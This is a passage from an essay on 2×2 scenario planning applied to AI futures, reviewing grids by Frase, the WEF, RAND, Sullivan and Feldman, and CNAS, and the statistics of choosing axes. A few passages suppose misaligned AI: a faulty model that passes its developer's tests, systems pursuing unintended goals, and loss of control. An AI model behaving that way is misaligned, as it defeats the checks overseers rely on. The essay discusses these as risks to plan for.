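But varying the speed means that Sequoia and Birch now differ in both the number of developers and the pace of progress. If a policy works in Sequoia and not in Birch, the government can't tell which difference is responsible. To find out, it would need more scenarios or a separate discussion in which it changed the speed within a single world.

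### Choosing signposts

Signposts for concentration are fairly easy to find. The government could count the organisations that have trained a model no more than six months behind the best one. If there are fewer than five by 2029, events are moving towards Sequoia or Banyan, and if there are more than fifteen, towards Birch or Hazel. Setting the thresholds in advance makes it harder for officials to explain away an unwelcome number.

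Alignment is much harder to monitor. Until 2033, Banyan looks like Sequoia from the outside because the faulty model passes its tests, so the government can't tell from a clean test result which of the two worlds it is in. It would learn more from whether independent auditors with full access to a model find faults that the developer's own tests missed. The time between releases is a weaker clue, since the companies in Banyan are racing.

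### What planners think the axes are for

Two planners can follow all of these steps and still disagree about how to interpret the matrix. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) argue in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that interpretations vary significantly even within intuitive logics. They contrast two, which they call "grid" and "frames", and discuss the advantages and drawbacks of each. They want planners to choose between the two knowingly, because they think the method is harder than it looks.

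A planner who takes the labels at face value treats the axes as scales and the scenarios as positions on them. In the example, a world with eight frontier developers would lie between Sequoia and Birch, and officials could plot the country's position each year. This makes the worlds easy to compare, but it also encourages people to settle on the middle of the grid, which no scenario describes.

A planner who treats the cells as frames would use each one as a separate way of understanding the situation. In Sequoia, AI policy resembles the regulation of a water company, and in Birch it resembles policing. These views have no halfway point, and officials might learn more from trying each one than from locating themselves between them. But frames are harder to compare, and much depends on how well someone writes them. If a team hasn't discussed which kind of matrix it is making, half its members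 may look for the country's coordinates while the rest try to see the problem differently.

The best evidence of what planners do in practice comes from *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006), for which van 't Klooster and van Asselt spent two years following professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. They attended more than twenty project and stakeholder meetings and read the project's documents. They found three coexisting interpretations of the axes, which they named backbone, building scaffold and foundation, whereas textbooks present the axes as a way to align different views.

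According to the European Environment Agency's summary, the team first thought of the axes as a backbone, meaning the two most important driving forces, which defined the scenarios. To identify these forces, it ran several rounds of a Delphi survey, questioning a panel repeatedly and showing its members the group's earlier answers. The stakeholders still largely rejected using only two axes. The team then presented the axes as a scaffold that would help people organise the workshops and be removed once the scenarios were finished. Some team members were uncomfortable with this and argued that the axes were a foundation and should stay, partly to keep the process transparent and partly because some readers would expect to see them.

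These differences affect how a team responds to criticism of its axes. If concentration is part of the backbone in the AI example, an official who thinks US–China agreement matters more has found a fault in the whole matrix. If concentration is scaffolding, the team can agree with the official and keep the matrix, as long as the four stories are useful. A foundation is in between, because the team admits it could have chosen other axes but insists on showing which ones it used.

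The Dutch project never settled the matter. Its several publications treated the axes in different ways, but van 't Klooster and van Asselt still regard it as a success. They studied only one institute, so their work can't show how common such disagreements are, but it does show that a project can finish without the consensus called for in much of the theory.

A team can also use axes only to display its scenarios. It writes the scenarios in some other way, then looks for two axes that happen to separate them and prints the grid in its report. This use, or showcase, isn't among the three interpretations in the 2006 study. It is harmless if the team discloses it. Otherwise readers will assume that the axes came from a ranking of driving forces and that the four worlds cover the main possibilities.

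### Drafting with language models

Planners have begun to use language models for some of this work. Ramirez and colleagues describe how Fazer and Unum did this with a University of Oxford procedure that starts with a "ghost scenario". This is the future that a company's current strategy assumes, often without anyone having written it down.

Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers agreed the business was making. In March 2024, twenty senior staff worked on eight of these assumptions in a two-day workshop. The planners explored the results further with language models, and within two months of starting they had about six scenarios, a few of which they later dropped. They took descriptions of 200 to 300 words from the workshops and asked a model to make them more captivating. They also asked it for a second opinion, including why a scenario might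 be implausible.

Unum's team started in January 2025 by grouping its executives' assumptions into 15 topics, including British healthcare and employment in an economy full of AI. It told a model to act as an expert scenario planner, argue for and against each assumption, and link to its sources, which the team then read itself. At a one-day workshop in February, groups took cards with the opposing claims and mapped sequences of events that could lead to particular outcomes by 2040. The team merged overlapping maps, which left the ghost scenario and three alternatives. A model turned these four scenarios into narratives, and the team made three-minute AI-generated videos from them. The executives saw the results in March.

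The scenarios tested two assumptions: whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. It isn't clear when Unum chose them. Early in the article, the strategy director selects two assumptions from a validated list, but the later account introduces them only after the workshop, when it says "the resulting scenarios" tested them. If the later account is right, the two assumptions would partly be a way to display stories that the groups had already mapped.

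Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time needed to produce narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. The evidence on quality is thinner. They report that "the refined outputs were judged to be of sufficient quality" to go into reports for senior management, but nobody compared them with scenarios people wrote unaided. Two of the four authors also work for these companies, and the other two run Oxford's scenario and foresight programmes. In a fairer test, readers would look for weak links in both kinds of narrative without knowing which was which.

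The savings also come in writing the stories, perhaps the part of the work that least needed help. A model can write a vivid account of Banyan in seconds, but that doesn't make the account plausible. According to a paper by Schoemaker, summarised in the European Environment Agency's review, extra detail makes a scenario seem more credible even though it lowers the scenario's probability. Asking for a more captivating draft may make this worse. A language model has also learned from many existing stories about AI, so it may return a familiar plot when the planners need an unfamiliar one.

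Ramirez and colleagues advise using models for brainstorming and leaving the reasoning to people. Fazer had outside experts review its scenario descriptions and check the underlying data. The government in the example could ask a model for twenty reasons why three companies might not stay ahead, and throw out the bad ones. It would still have to decide for itself whether pace and alignment are independent, because that decision determines which four worlds it writes about.

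## Which axes have AI foresight groups chosen?

Recent scenario projects mostly focus on how far and how fast AI will progress, and who will be able to build or use it. They turn these questions into axes in different ways, and few projects give as full a reason for their choice as the invented government did when it replaced pace with concentration. Some of their grids have eight cells, and one has an axis that lists outcomes instead of causes.

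### Automation and the future of work

Peter Frase, a sociologist and an editor of the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, published the essay *Four Futures* there in December 2011. It later appeared in Spanish as *Cuatro futuros para armar*, and he expanded it into a book, *Four Futures* (2016).

Frase assumes that machines can do almost all the work, so automation is a predetermined element in his matrix. He doesn't claim to have proved this. He told Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, an interview for the news site Truthout, that people might still move into some new kind of employment, as they once moved from farms to factories. He was more interested in a world that needs much less work.

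Frase gets four societies by crossing the answers to two questions that remain open. The first is whether there will be enough cheap energy and raw material to give everyone a high standard of living. The second is whether people will share what the machines produce as equals or an elite will control it.

- **Communism (abundance, equality).** Everyone has what they need, and people take up whatever projects they find fulfilling, as volunteers already do on Wikipedia. They still compete for reputation, but money no longer decides everything else.
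- **Rentism (abundance, hierarchy).** Machines could make almost anything for next to nothing, but the owners of patents and copyrights charge a fee for every copy. With few jobs left, people struggle to earn the money for the fees, and the owners' profits depend on those fees.
- **Socialism (scarcity, equality).** Machines do the work, but the environment can't support unlimited consumption. Society has to plan how much each person may consume.
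- **Exterminism (scarcity, hierarchy).** The rich no longer need workers, and there isn't enough for everyone. They retreat behind walls, drones and surveillance systems and leave everyone else to die.

Frase's matrix is a true two-by-two, though he ran no workshop and ranked no driving forces. He took one material question and one political question from Marxist theory and used them to argue that the same machines could support very different societies. Rentism is his answer to futurists who expect technology to bring leisure automatically. The equality axis has a good end and a bad one, which Nova advises against, but Frase wants readers to know which futures to fight for. This puts him closer to the French school than to intuitive logics.

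The New Inquiry's *The End Is Always Near*, a review of Frase's *Four Futures*, objects that the scheme leaves out an infinite number of futures based on other axes, which is true of any matrix. A more specific weakness is that all four of Frase's worlds depend on automation, so none of them describes what happens if it stalls.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (January 2026), a white paper about work in 2030, treats AI progress as uncertain. On its "AI advancement" axis, the pace and scale of progress in AI's capabilities and autonomy are either exponential or incremental. On its "workforce readiness" axis, the skills workers need in an economy that relies on AI are either widespread or limited. AI keeps improving at both ends of the first axis, so none of the four scenarios includes a halt in progress.

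**Supercharged Progress (exponential, widespread).** Education changes fast enough for workers to keep up. Many occupations disappear, and people supervise AI systems instead, in some cases hundreds of "digital employees" each. World output grows by nearly 10% a year. But safety nets are strained, and wages fall sharply in most sectors while people with AI skills earn a growing premium.

In **the Age of Displacement** (exponential, limited), schools and training barely change. Firms can't find the staff they need, and automating a job costs much less than retraining people, so they automate as fast as they can. Technology's share of work tasks rises from 22% in 2025 to more than half by 2030. The few companies that control the main models and computing power become almost like states, and governments lose tax revenue just as unemployment rises.

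**Co-Pilot Economy (incremental, widespread).** The AI investment bubble bursts in the mid-2020s, and funding for frontier companies dries up. Early job losses lead to heavy investment in training, so AI skills become as common as digital skills were at the start of the decade. People use AI for particular tasks but make the main decisions themselves. Productivity grows steadily, without a sudden shock to employment.

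**Stalled Progress (incremental, limited).** AI gets better, but breakthroughs are rare and expensive, and few workers can use the tools well. Firms automate routine tasks to fill vacancies, but only a few gain much. Young people find fewer entry-level jobs, while skilled trades and manual work become more valuable.

This is also a true two-by-two matrix, but the World Economic Forum discloses little about how it chose the axes. It reports a survey in which 72% of chief strategy officers named the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies among the most impactful trends of the next five years, and 24% named talent shortages and changes in the workforce. A critical uncertainty must be hard to predict as well as impactful, but the Forum gives no scores for uncertainty and no list of rejected candidates. It held workshops with strategy officers and experts, but describes them mainly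 as a source for its business advice.

The axes suit a paper about jobs, although they probably aren't independent. The faster AI improves, the sooner skills go out of date and the harder it is to keep a workforce ready. Supercharged Progress therefore requires what the Forum calls a "radical redesign" of education and training, completed within about four years of publication. The Forum doesn't explain how any country would manage this. The Co-Pilot Economy is easier to believe, because early job losses give people a reason to train and slow progress gives them time. Readiness is also hard to track because, as the Forum notes, AI literacy has no standard global measure.

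Inequality widens in all four of the Forum's worlds, which makes it a predetermined element in practice, though the Forum doesn't present it as one. Frase instead treats inequality as one of his two main uncertainties. A finance minister planning from these matrices would find no world in the Forum's where automation and equality increase together, and none in Frase's where AI disappoints. GO-Science's warning about positive names also applies to Supercharged Progress, which sounds like the world to aim for even though most people in it earn less.

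### Who builds AGI and who gains from it

RAND's scenarios are about power between states. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sorts four near-term scenarios by a single factor, who controls AI development: American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international partnership of governments, companies and researchers. The experts consulted for the paper thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance.

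Two years later, a partly different team at RAND published a larger scheme in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). They assume that AGI, which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, is possible and will transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest impact, including unlikely ones, because a small chance of catastrophe may still justify preparing for it.

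One axis is the centralisation of AGI development, which ranges from a single actor or small coalition in the lead to several actors in a close race. Interviewees regularly named this as an important influence on geopolitics. Pavel and colleagues also chose it because American policy can affect it, for example through export controls on advanced chips. That is an unusual reason for choosing an axis. Fazer's planners, for instance, looked for changes outside their company. If Washington can influence centralisation, each row of the grid is partly a situation to prepare for and partly a policy choice.

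The other axis is the geopolitical outcome. It has four positions because the experts disliked a simple choice between "America wins" and "America loses".

| | AGI empowers the US | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
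| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in America, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. AGI helps attackers and defenders about equally, so it doesn't upset the military balance. The United States and its allies adopt it quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, and the rivals fall behind.

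In Cold War 2, similar restrictions fail. AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and America and China end up with roughly equivalent systems. This counts as a gain for China because the United States has lost its clear lead.

In the Wild Frontier scenario, AGI is cheap, and corporations, criminals and political radicals all get hold of it. Some developers take risks with dangerous systems, and governments wear themselves out responding. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into signing a treaty to restrict AGI development. America and China both evade it, so the label "halted" fits this scenario only loosely.

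In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. The American government decides that wide access is too dangerous and takes direct control of development. America's rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits regimes with centralised control. China exports surveillance technology and infrastructure, while America struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest. The great powers fare worst in the last two scenarios. In The AGI Coup, centralised development weakens America and its adversaries alike, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing, war halts development.

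The geopolitical axis in RAND's grid is a result, which changes how a planner can use the grid. The axes of the French oil matrix were causes, so Shell could ask how a refinery would fare under each combination. RAND's column headings are the outcomes an American official would most want to predict. Suppose the official is deciding whether to tighten export controls. The controls can succeed in The New '90s, and they fail in The Wild Frontier, but RAND had to make them succeed or fail to reach the outcome at the top of each column. The official therefore can't learn from the eight scenarios whether the controls are likely to work.

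The causes appear in the assumptions that Pavel and colleagues list after each scenario. Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier share a row and differ mainly in how much AGI costs to build. The coalition scenario and The New '90s share a column and differ partly in whether AI favours attackers. A planner who wanted a conventional matrix could cross cost with the balance between attack and defence, then work out who gains in each cell. One cell would contain cheap AGI that mainly helps defenders, and nobody would know in advance which of RAND's columns it belonged in. Working that out could lead to a result the planner didn't expect, which can't happen when the columns are themselves outcomes.

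Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not fully independent. Cheaper training, for example, would let more actors build AGI and make it harder for any one country to dominate. This dependence would be a serious fault in a grid of causes, but it matters less here because their approach draws on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners list a plan's assumptions and watch for signs that they no longer hold. A reader can start with an outcome and ask what must have happened to produce it, much as in backcasting, except that RAND also works back from undesirable futures.

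The choice of outcomes also limits who can use the grid. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which America and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but folded it into the first two columns because one side would usually gain more. That outcome could matter more to a government in Brazil or Kenya than any of the four in the table.

### Why Sullivan and Feldman added a third axis

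Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the American government. In the Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) took their axes from disagreements about American AI policy. They describe no survey, workshop or ranking used to choose them. They complain that each side assumes a particular future without saying so, and they reduce these assumptions to three questions.

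- **Will AI reach superintelligence?** By this they mean AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which hits limits for an extended period and may be excellent at mathematics or coding but poor at judgement.
- **Is it easy to catch up with a breakthrough?** It is easy if rivals can steal a model, or train a weaker one to imitate it. It is hard if the best AI also depends on specialised hardware, unusual data and experienced people.
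- **Is China racing to the frontier?** If not, it is concentrating on using existing AI and expects to copy American advances later.

The three questions have two answers each, which gives eight worlds in a two-by-two-by-two matrix. It can also be read as a pair of two-by-two matrices, one with superintelligence and one without. The table summarises the article's account of each world.

| | China races | China does not race |
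|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to catch up** | World One: an arms race | World Two: America alone at the top |
| **Superintelligence, easy to catch up** | World Three: superintelligence spreads everywhere | World Four: a brief American lead |
| **Bounded AI, hard to catch up** | World Five: a long contest over innovation | World Six: a comfortable American lead |
| **Bounded AI, easy to catch up** | World Seven: a race to sell AI abroad | World Eight: AI as an ordinary technology |

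World One and World Eight are opposites. In World One, whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them, and guard model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) against theft. It would also need to work with Beijing on keeping superintelligence under human control, perhaps through an agreement to limit development. World Eight looks more like the competition over 5G mobile networks. America leads in innovation, but others easily copy its advances, open models dominate, and the main question is whose systems the rest of the world buys.

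The third axis matters most for distinguishing World One from World Two. In both, superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, so a two-axis matrix would put them in the same cell. But in World Two China isn't racing, and the United States probably doesn't need a Manhattan Project. It could slow down on its own to let safety work catch up, and its main foreign policy problem would be persuading other countries to trust it with so much power. A planner with only two axes would have to choose between a Manhattan Project and a slowdown without knowing whether China was racing.

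Sullivan and Feldman chose China for this axis because it is currently America's main competitor in frontier AI, and they would change the matrix if other competitors became important. A different matrix could have used the behaviour of private companies, which build most frontier AI and, as the article notes, don't always share the government's interests. The choice of China reflects the intended readers, who work on national security.

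This axis also has the weakest case for being independent of the other two. The article concedes that China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it expects catching up to be, which are the subjects of the other axes. In World Two, China would "likely flip into racing mode overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so World Two may be a stage on the way to World One. World Two could still be worth planning for, because the United States would have choices there that it would soon lose.

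A yes-or-no answer may not suit China either. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, uses four interpretations of China's behaviour to judge whether it is pursuing AGI, and concludes that a messy mixture of all four describes it best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. Sullivan and Feldman expect this kind of objection, and reply that Chinese institutions may behave differently from one another but the country as a whole will approximate one pattern or the other. That may be good enough for a first discussion, but an intelligence analyst would find it difficult to place China on the axis today, and much of the advice depends on where China falls.

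The axis for catching up has another problem, which is clearest in World Three, where superintelligence spreads quickly. American chip controls are nearly useless if catching up is easy because China has developed its own chips and software, but they could still delay rivals who catch up by stealing models or learning new methods quickly. Both cases are at the "easy" end of the axis, although they call for different policies. Sullivan and Feldman handle this by discussing both cases inside the scenario, much as the invented government varied the pace of progress inside its four worlds.

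They also allow for middle positions on each axis, and accept that American decisions can shift the outcome along it. Tighter export controls, for example, could make catching up harder. As with RAND's centralisation axis, the planner's own decisions partly determine which scenario it will face.

### Axes added afterwards, and schemes without them

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. The Centre derived the scenarios from a larger set of factors, so this is the showcase use of axes. The Centre says that the two dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

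Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses two scenarios for America and China in 2028 rather than a grid. They differ on whether China catches up, which is also the issue in Sullivan and Feldman's second question. Anthropic uses them to argue that the United States and its allies should avoid making it easier for China to do so. Two scenarios suit this argument because they leave the reader with one decision. But they can't show how that decision would work out if another assumption, such as the importance of being first, were wrong.

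CNAS describes four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. It could also have used a matrix, since crossing whether America has AGI with whether China has it gives four cells. CNAS assumes from the start that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the choices and risks for Washington and Beijing would change as each gets closer to it.

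The four-cell version would omit the cusp, when one state is close to AGI but neither has it yet. This may be one of the most dangerous moments, because a government that sees its rival about to succeed must quickly decide whether to interfere. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how America might try to stop China from developing AGI. The order of events matters more in that exercise than which states end up with AGI.

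CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody can observe its arrival. A government might think both countries were still pursuing AGI when one already had it. This would also be a problem for a matrix with AGI as an axis, but it is worse for phases because a planner has to know which phase has begun.

CNAS also separates having AGI from gaining power through it, whereas RAND's outcome columns tend to combine the two. To gain power from AGI, a state would have to find tasks for which it was useful and cheaper than the alternatives. The report suggests five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, including faster economic growth, new military capabilities and large-scale loss of control. A state could therefore build AGI first and still gain little, or lose control of it and end up weaker.

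### Comparing the axes and horizons

The table covers the four main cases, and CNAS for contrast. "Past AGI" means that at least one scenario describes a world where AGI, or something more capable, already exists.

| Source | Axes or dimensions | Form | Horizon | Past AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frase | Abundance or scarcity; equality or hierarchy | Two-by-two | After capitalism, no date | Yes, in effect |
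| World Economic Forum | Exponential or incremental AI progress; widespread or limited workforce readiness | Two-by-two | 2030 | No |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised AGI development; four geopolitical outcomes | Two-by-four | Long run | Yes, except where development halts |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Superintelligence or bounded AI; easy or hard to catch up; China racing or not | Two-by-two-by-two | No date | Yes, in four of eight worlds |
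| CNAS | None: four phases in the pursuit of AGI | Sequence | Coming years and decades | Yes, in the last two phases |

The Forum uses AI progress as an axis, as do Sullivan and Feldman, and the Centre for Future Generations uses it to display its scenarios. The Forum's axis is the speed of progress up to 2030, while Sullivan and Feldman's is whether AI eventually reaches superintelligence or runs into limits first. If AI progressed rapidly until 2030 and then plateaued for a long time, the Forum would call its progress exponential and Sullivan and Feldman would call it bounded.

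The other recurring subject is how many actors can build the most advanced AI. RAND and the Centre for Future Generations use this as an axis. Sullivan and Feldman use one of its causes, how easily breakthroughs can be copied, since easier copying lets more actors reach the frontier. The Forum's readiness axis concerns who can use AI, so a country could rank high on it without having any company able to train a frontier model.

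None of the cases in the table uses alignment as an axis, although it had the highest score in the invented government's ranking. RAND's coalition scenario assumes that developers can make AGI reliable, while The Wild Frontier includes systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage within some of the worlds. They suggest that if superintelligence came within reach, their first axis could be replaced by one running from beneficial to dangerous superintelligence. It would be better to examine that uncertainty earlier, since a government may need years to build the expertise to tell the two apart.

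In the Forum's Supercharged Progress scenario, rapid advances have brought AGI much nearer and the risks already worry investors, but the scenario ends before AGI arrives. Frase never uses the term, but an economy that needs no human labour would require machines capable enough to meet most definitions of AGI. RAND goes past AGI in the six scenarios where development isn't halted. Sullivan and Feldman also go past it in Worlds One to Four if America or a rival builds the superintelligence that is possible in those worlds. Their bounded worlds are harder to classify, because a system that excelled at science and coding but had poor judgement would fail RAND's definition of AGI and might meet a looser one.

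## What is lost when many uncertainties are reduced to two?

Sullivan and Feldman's third question doubled the number of worlds from four to eight. Each further yes-or-no question would double it again, so n binary uncertainties give 2ⁿ combinations. Nine uncertainties give 512 combinations, and a two-by-two matrix describes four of them.

The number of possible combinations grows faster when uncertainties have more than two outcomes. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) describes a project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps essential production and infrastructure running in a crisis. In 2017 its planners chose ten uncertainties for scenarios of 2030 and defined four outcomes for each, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.

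### What happens to the other seven

If a team crosses two of its nine uncertainties, each cell of the matrix still contains 128 combinations of the other seven (2⁷).

The team can give an uncertainty that is not on either axis the same outcome in all four scenarios, as the World Economic Forum did with rising inequality. This in effect makes it a predetermined element. The team can also leave the uncertainty out, but readers will then supply their own assumptions, and two officials may agree that a policy works in a scenario while imagining different versions of that scenario.

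Or the team can fill in the outcome separately for each scenario by asking what the axes would probably lead to. Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe this as the usual procedure, and the invented government did it with the pace of progress. It makes the worlds richer but is hard to do well, because nine uncertainties form 36 pairs, and the two in any pair might affect each other. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, point out that people can think about only a limited number of concepts at once, so they are likely to struggle with the interactions among many driving forces unless they have a structured way to break the problem down.

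### When the axes are correlated

The invented government dropped pace as an axis partly because it suspected that fast progress would make alignment harder. Suppose it had kept both axes and thought each outcome on each axis had a probability of one half.

Let X be +1 if progress is fast and −1 if it is slow, and let Y be +1 if alignment fails and −1 if it holds. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so X and Y both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation r is the average of X times Y. That product is +1 in the two matching cells (fast progress with failure, slow progress with success) and −1 in the two opposite cells. If the matching cells have a total probability of m, then r = m − (1 − m), which gives m = (1 + r)/2. The two matching cells are equally likely because every outcome has the same probability, and so are the two opposite cells. Each matching cell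 therefore has a probability of (1 + r)/4, and each opposite cell has a probability of (1 − r)/4.

| Correlation | Each matching cell | Each opposite cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 2.5% |

At a correlation of 0.6, two of the four scenarios share 80% of the probability. Independent axes can also give the scenarios unequal probabilities if the outcomes on each axis aren't equally likely. If the bad outcome on each axis has a 20% chance, the scenario with two bad outcomes has only a 4% chance and the scenario with no bad outcomes has a 64% chance.

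A correlation of 0.6 may be too high for most pairs of axes. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki believe that people without data often overestimate correlations, and they suggest keeping them between about −0.5 and 0.5 (*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, 2025). At a correlation of 0.5, two of the four cells would each have a probability of 37.5%, and the other two would each have 12.5%.

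But a correlation near zero doesn't prove that two uncertainties are independent. Aalto and colleagues give the example of competition and innovation, whose relationship some economic research has found to be an inverted U. Innovation is highest at a middling level of competition, so the two can be strongly linked and still have almost no correlation. Scenarios that assume either monopoly or fierce competition would leave out the most innovative case.

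### Should anyone write up an unlikely cell?

The method of Aalto and colleagues would often leave out some of the four combinations in a two-by-two matrix. They treat each uncertainty as a continuous scale and find the principal components, which are the directions in which the possible futures vary most. Then they put a scenario at each end of the most important ones, which gives two, four or six scenarios. For two uncertainties with a correlation of r, the variances in the two directions are 1 + r and 1 − r. If fast progress and failed alignment have a correlation of 0.6, these are 1.6 and 0.4. The second direction gets no scenarios because its variance is only a quarter of the first, and their rule requires at least a third. The government would write only about fast progress with failed alignment and slow progress with successful alignment.

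Dismissing a cell with a 10% chance seems too hasty, because the cost of being unprepared matters as well as the probability. If, for illustration, being unprepared would cost the country 50 billion in one of the 10% cells and 10 billion in one of the 40% cells, the expected losses would be 5 billion and 4 billion, so the less likely cell would deserve slightly more attention.

The correlation may also change. Aalto and colleagues recall that before 1970, Keynesian economists assumed that inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions. After the first oil shock, both were high. A planner who had built a matrix from these two variables in 1970 and discarded the unlikely cells would have discarded the one where both were high.

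A better test of a cell is whether it would change a decision. A government that would respond to failed alignment the same way whether progress was fast or slow doesn't need both stories. It could drop the two unlikely cells and divide each likely one by a third uncertainty, such as concentration. If each likely cell had a 40% chance, and concentration were independent and evenly balanced, this would give four scenarios with a 20% chance each. The government would have no story for the remaining 20%, but it would learn something about a third uncertainty.

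### Opposed developments that occur together

Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, are also concerned with trends and countertrends that happen at the same time. A matrix has a cell for an unlikely combination, but it may have no place for these. For example, developers might release stronger open models every year while the leading companies become more secretive about their best ones. AI would then be getting both more open and more closed. The midpoint of an axis from open to closed would not describe this, because it would suggest moderate openness everywhere.

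The count of 512 also leaves out futures in which an uncertainty goes both ways at once. Allowing that third outcome for each of the nine uncertainties would give 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations.

Postma and Liebl trace the problem partly to the Shell tradition's insistence on causality and consistency. They want planners to accept a "paradoxical trend" as a driver of the future, and propose recombinant, context and inconsistent scenarios as ways to include it.

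Some paradoxes disappear when a team words its uncertainties more carefully. For example, it could split the open-or-closed axis into how capable the best open models are and how much the leading companies reveal about their own. Both can be high without contradiction, but the team then has one more uncertainty and still only two axes. Dropping the demand for consistency altogether would also be risky, because consistency is one of the few grounds a team has for rejecting a bad story.

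### How much two drivers can explain

Even two well-chosen axes may account for little of how things turn out. Suppose a country's situation in 2036 is a score made by adding up nine independent drivers with equal variances. The variances of independent drivers add up, so knowing how two of them turned out accounts for 2/9, or 22%, of the score's variance. The typical error in guessing the score, measured by standard deviation, falls by only 12%, because the square root of 7/9 is 0.88.

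Suppose each driver is equally likely to add a point to the country's score or take one away. In the best-looking cell, where both axes turn out well, the country starts with two points. It will still end up below zero, and so be a bad world, if at least five of the other seven drivers go badly. That happens in 29 of the 128 combinations, or 23% of the time.

Two drivers can account for much more of the variance if the drivers are unequal. When each driver is multiplied by a weight, its share of the variance depends on the square of that weight. If two drivers have a weight of 3 and the other seven have a weight of 1, the two large ones contribute 18 of the 25 units of variance, or 72%. This is the strongest argument for a two-by-two matrix, because a few forces often do matter much more than the rest.

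The team still has to find the two large drivers. If it chose one large driver and one small one, its axes would explain 40% of the variance, and if it chose two small ones, 8%. Ranking the forces by impact is supposed to prevent this, but the impact scores are guesses. A team may also have a good reason to pass over a large driver, as the government did when it replaced pace with concentration.

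Drivers can also interact. Suppose fast progress makes outcomes better if alignment holds and worse if it fails, by the same amount. Pace alone would explain none of the variance in outcomes, since its good and bad effects cancel out, but pace and alignment together could explain a lot. A matrix with both as axes would capture this, although a team that scored each driver separately might never have chosen pace. If the matrix included pace but not alignment, each cell would mix very good worlds with very bad ones. Other interactions reduce the number of scenarios a team needs, as at Mont Fleur.

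The Finnish project gives some idea of how much two dimensions can capture. Seeve and Vilkkumaa plotted the 10,000 most consistent combinations on a plane, using a statistical method that preserves as much of the difference between them as two dimensions can. The first dimension accounted for 21.9% of the variation and the second for 8.9%, about 31% together. Two dimensions picked at random would be expected to account for about 7%, so this is a good map, but it leaves out more than two-thirds of the variation. Two of the five scenarios the planners chose differ mostly in ways the map can't show.

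These dimensions were mathematical blends of all ten uncertainties, and no pair of ordinary axes would have kept more. But the 31% measures how much the combinations differ from each other, and some of those differences may hardly matter to Finland, so two axes could still explain most of what its planners cared about.

### Covering every pair

Writing 512 scenarios is impractical, but a team could make sure that, for every pair of uncertainties, each of the four combinations of outcomes appears in at least one scenario. This helps because plans often fail when two things go wrong together. A government might cope with either powerful AI models that anyone can download or an understaffed police force, but be overwhelmed by both at once.

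A two-by-two matrix shows all four combinations of its two axes. But nine uncertainties with two values each form 36 pairs, which gives 144 pairwise combinations, and a matrix that holds the other seven uncertainties fixed shows only 53 of them.

If three uncertainties can each be high or low, four scenarios are enough to show all four combinations of any two. In the first scenario, all three are high. In each of the others, a different one is high and the remaining two are low.

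Four scenarios can show all four high-low combinations of every pair of uncertainties when there are three uncertainties, but not when there are four. Every combination of a pair must appear exactly once, so each uncertainty must be high in exactly two scenarios. The labels are arbitrary, so whatever happens in scenario 1 can be called high. Each uncertainty is then high in scenario 1 and in one other scenario, which can only be 2, 3 or 4. A fourth uncertainty would have to repeat the pattern of one of the first three, so no scenario would show one of those two high and the other low.

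Six scenarios, however, can cover every pair for up to ten uncertainties. Give each uncertainty a different set of three scenarios that includes scenario 1, and make it high in those three and low in the rest. Two more scenarios have to be chosen from the remaining five to complete each set, and there are ten ways to do that. With the uncertainties named A to J, the result is:

| Scenario | High outcomes (all others are low) |
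|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
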